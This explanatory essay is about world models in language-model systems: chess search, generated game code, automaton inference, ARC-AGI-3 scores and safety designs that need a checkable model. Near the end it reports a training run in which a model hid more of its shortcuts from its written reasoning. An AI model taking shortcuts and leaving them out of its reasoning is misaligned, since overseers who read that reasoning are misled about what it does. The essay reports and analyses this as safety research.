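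*Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) extends the idea by also giving the simulation the agent's current understanding of the rules. The language model writes out its reasoning, then describes the predicted next state in a sentence. *From Word to World*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, treats language modelling as predicting the next state in a text environment. The Decoder's *LLMs could serve as world models for training AI agents, study finds* reports that models with 1.5 billion parameters did well in structured environments, but complex environments required larger models and more data.

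### Search outside and inside the model

In Hao and colleagues' design, the search program is separate from the language model. A model can also learn to write out the whole search itself. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues at Google DeepMind built both versions from the same network in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024).

A transformer with 2.7 billion parameters was trained only on text records of chess, Connect Four, Hex and a version of chess with shuffled starting positions. Given a chess position and a move, the network can write out the new position. It can also list the legal moves with an estimated chance of winning for each. It learned these estimates from Stockfish's evaluations.

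In the *external* version, a Monte Carlo tree search calls the network for each new position, and no chess program supplies the rules. If the network's output has the wrong format, the search abandons that branch. The search can't detect a properly formatted output that describes the wrong board, but such errors are rare. The network wrote the correct next position 99.6% of the time even on randomly generated boards that never occur in normal play.

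| Player | Simulated lines per move | Estimated chess rating |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | none | 2923 |
| Network with external search | 100 | 2988 |
| Network with external search | 500 | 3131 |
| Network with external search | 2,000 | 3209 |
| Stockfish, strongest setting tested | its own search | 3474 |

The ratings are approximate, partly because the searches would be too slow for the fast games that define the scale. The rating scale within the study's own tournament avoids this problem. On that scale, 2,000 simulations were worth 340 points, and by the usual Elo formula the expected score against the network without search is

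1 / (1 + 10^(−340/400)) ≈ 0.88

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

For the *internal* version, Schultz and colleagues trained the network further on search trees written out as text. It then produced a whole tree in one response, with the positions, their values and a final choice. In one example, the network first ranked a move to d6 highest. After writing out its three best moves one step further, it switched to a capture on g6, which was the only winning move.

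The internal version also played better when it wrote larger trees, up to four moves wide and two deep. Its ratings aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because Schultz and colleagues stopped these games as soon as one side had a decisive advantage. They did this because the network sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in winning positions. So the study shows that both kinds of search help, but not which is better.

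Internal search is a clear case of a network comparing alternatives before it acts, since anyone can read them. The network learned to do this from example chess searches with evaluations from a chess program, so we can't tell from this result whether it could search in a game it had never trained on.

### Rules as code

In all of these text-based systems, a reader can check any state but can't read the rule that produced it, because the transition is still a computation inside a network. Generated code puts the transition in the open too:

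| Method | State | Transition | What compares futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Text | Inside the network | Often nothing |
| Language model with external search | Text | Inside the network | A separate program |
| Internal search | Text | Inside the network | The network, in text |
| Generated program with search | Data in a program | Code | A separate program |

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write such programs. Gemini received a game's rules in English and the records of five games, then wrote Python functions for the legal moves, the next state, what each player can see, the chance events and the rewards.

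An automatic procedure turned the game records into tests. For the lamp, one test might check that a press changes "off" to "on". When the program failed a test, the error message went back to Gemini, which revised the code. This continued until the program passed every test or the calls ran out. Then a conventional tree search chose the moves by running 1,000 simulations on the program, without further use of Gemini.

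The researchers used ten games, four of which they had invented so that Gemini couldn't know them from its training. In the five games where players can see everything, the programs were correct or nearly so, and searching with them beat letting Gemini 2.5 Pro choose its own moves. When the same search used the true rules instead, neither version clearly beat the other in any of these games, so translating the rules into code seems to have hardly weakened play.

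Games with hidden information are harder, because the search has to guess what the player can't see, such as an opponent's cards. Gemini therefore also wrote a function that makes up a history of the game consistent with what the player has observed. This table gives the results on new games, with the game records used in training revealing the hidden cards:

| Game | Transition tests passed | Made-up histories that fit | Calls to Gemini |
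|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 99.8% | 100% | 4 |
| Quadranto (invented) | 100% | 98.6% | 6 |
| Bargaining | 98.3% | 100% | 23 |
| Hand of war (invented) | 98.1% | 93.6% | 144 |
| Gin rummy | 74.6% | 53.8% | 500 |

The search matched or beat Gemini in all of these except Hand of war, which makes nine games out of ten. The gin rummy result is less impressive because Gemini often forfeited by failing to give a valid move. Lehrach and colleagues attribute the errors in the gin rummy program to the game's multi-stage scoring. If a quarter of all transitions were wrong and the errors were independent, a ten-move simulation would be entirely correct only about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰).

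A program that passes its tests can still be missing a rule. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a search can use generated code immediately, without training, assuming the code has the rules right. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) concluded that high accuracy on randomly played games is not enough to show that a program is good enough to use in play.

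For example, suppose a rule matters once in every 1,000 moves of random play. A test on 500 random moves would miss it 61% of the time (0.999⁵⁰⁰), and a program without the rule would then get a perfect score, even though a skilled opponent might use the rule in every game. The model of Connect-4 that ignored the board looked nearly perfect for a similar reason. But when someone finds that a program is missing a rule, they can add it, and the correction applies to every position. There is no comparable repair yet for a network like TaxiGPT.

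### Discovering the rules

Gemini had the rules of each game in English, but an agent in an unfamiliar world may have to discover them. Menaged, Lior and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* using hidden automata, the kind of system that Vafa and colleagues used for their behavioural tests. Each automaton reads words made of the letters a and b and accepts some of them. If b is a press and a is a pause, the lamp is a two-state automaton that accepts any word that leaves the lamp on.

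An agent could query whether the hidden automaton accepts a particular word, or propose a complete automaton. If the proposal was wrong, the agent received a word that one automaton accepts and the other rejects. In one case, the hidden automaton accepted every word with at least one b. Gemini 3.1 Pro first proposed an automaton that accepts nothing, and received "bba", which the hidden one accepts. It then proposed one that accepts everything, and received "aaa", which the hidden one rejects. Its third proposal was correct. TTT, a standard algorithm for this problem, needed nine queries.

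The models did worse as the automata grew. With four or five states, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 85% of the automata, while the three models that didn't reason before answering identified none. With eight or nine states, no model identified more than a quarter. The agents were allowed twice as many queries as the better of two standard algorithms needed, and those algorithms always succeed.

An agent can fail because it asks the wrong questions or because it draws the wrong conclusions. To tell these apart, *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* ran programs that infer automata from fixed examples on the answers each agent had collected. If one of these programs could identify the automaton, the agent already had enough information. Every model failed in both ways, but the weaker models failed mostly by asking the wrong questions. After about 60 queries, even the most consistent model could have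 deduced the answers to about a fifth of its queries.

The setup made the task harder than necessary. The agents could see their earlier queries and proposals but not their earlier reasoning, so they had to reconstruct their ideas at every step. Their only tools were the two kinds of query. An agent that could run code might have written one of the standard algorithms, which would be another way of moving the work out of the network.

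General-purpose models have also improved very quickly at this sort of task. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to experiment to learn what each action does and how to win. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1% (*ARC-AGI-3*). By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

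These scores don't show where the systems keep their models of the games. A system could track a game in its activations, describe it in a chain of thought, or do both, and it would get the same score for the same actions. Astra's scores on the two setups differ by about 30 points, so the setup around a network can greatly affect its score, but the scores don't show whether a better written record caused the difference.

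Experiments could distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers could change a fact in the system's written notes partway through a game, such as the location of a key, and check whether its next actions fit the altered notes or the actual game. This would be the text version of flipping a disc in OthelloGPT's internal board state. They could also stop the system from writing between actions and measure how far its score falls. A very small drop would mean that the system had made little use of its notes.

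### What the written steps leave out

The second experiment matters because a written state can also go unused, as when a model describes a situation in its chain of thought and then bases its action on something else. The reasoning models in Lepori and colleagues' study failed on hidden grids partly because their written descriptions were wrong, but a description can also omit details and so hide what the model is doing.

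Training can cause this. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. By Google's figures, the model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who only read the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

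The run shows that pressure on the text can make what a model writes differ from what it does. It was about shortcuts rather than the state of a game or a city, so it doesn't show how often written states are misleading. A generated game program is safer in this respect. The search in Lehrach and colleagues' system has access only to the code, so information that Gemini left out of the program can't affect the moves.

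There is also an incentive to reason without words, since text is slow to produce and holds little information per word. Zidan and colleagues describe systems that move reasoning steps into activations. One of them, Coconut, reasons with continuous vectors and can explore several branches at once. Such a system could keep the extra steps that a chain of thought provides, but people would need a decoder to follow them.

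### Safety plans that need a readable model

Some researchers want explicit world models for safety. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification. For the lamp, the specification might be that the light is never off for more than a minute, and the verifier would use the transition rule to check that the system's plan for pressing the button meets this requirement.

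*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. One part generates theories to explain the data, and the other uses them to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. This resembles Wong and colleagues' division between a model and an inference procedure. The Scientist AI could act as a guard that estimates how likely another system's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

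Both proposals need a world model that people or programs can check, so a hidden model wouldn't be enough, however accurate. Researchers needed the true map to find the one inside TaxiGPT, and nobody has a true map of everything that a powerful AI system might affect.

The main objection is that a proof about a model applies to the world only as far as the model is accurate. This is the missing-variable problem again, with higher stakes. If a model of a power station omits the possibility that a worker will override an alarm, a valid proof of safety can fail to hold when someone does, and nothing in the proof would show this in advance. Writing a complete model is also very hard. Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't finish writing the rules of gin rummy in 500 attempts. Newer models would surely do better, but people had already written those rules down, and a system like a power station may have no such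 complete set of rules.

A more cautious model could include many possible rules instead of one, so that a guarantee holds whichever is true. The guarantee could still fail because of something nobody thought to include. The approach is therefore most convincing for systems whose rules people set, such as software, and least convincing for an AI system that acts freely among people.
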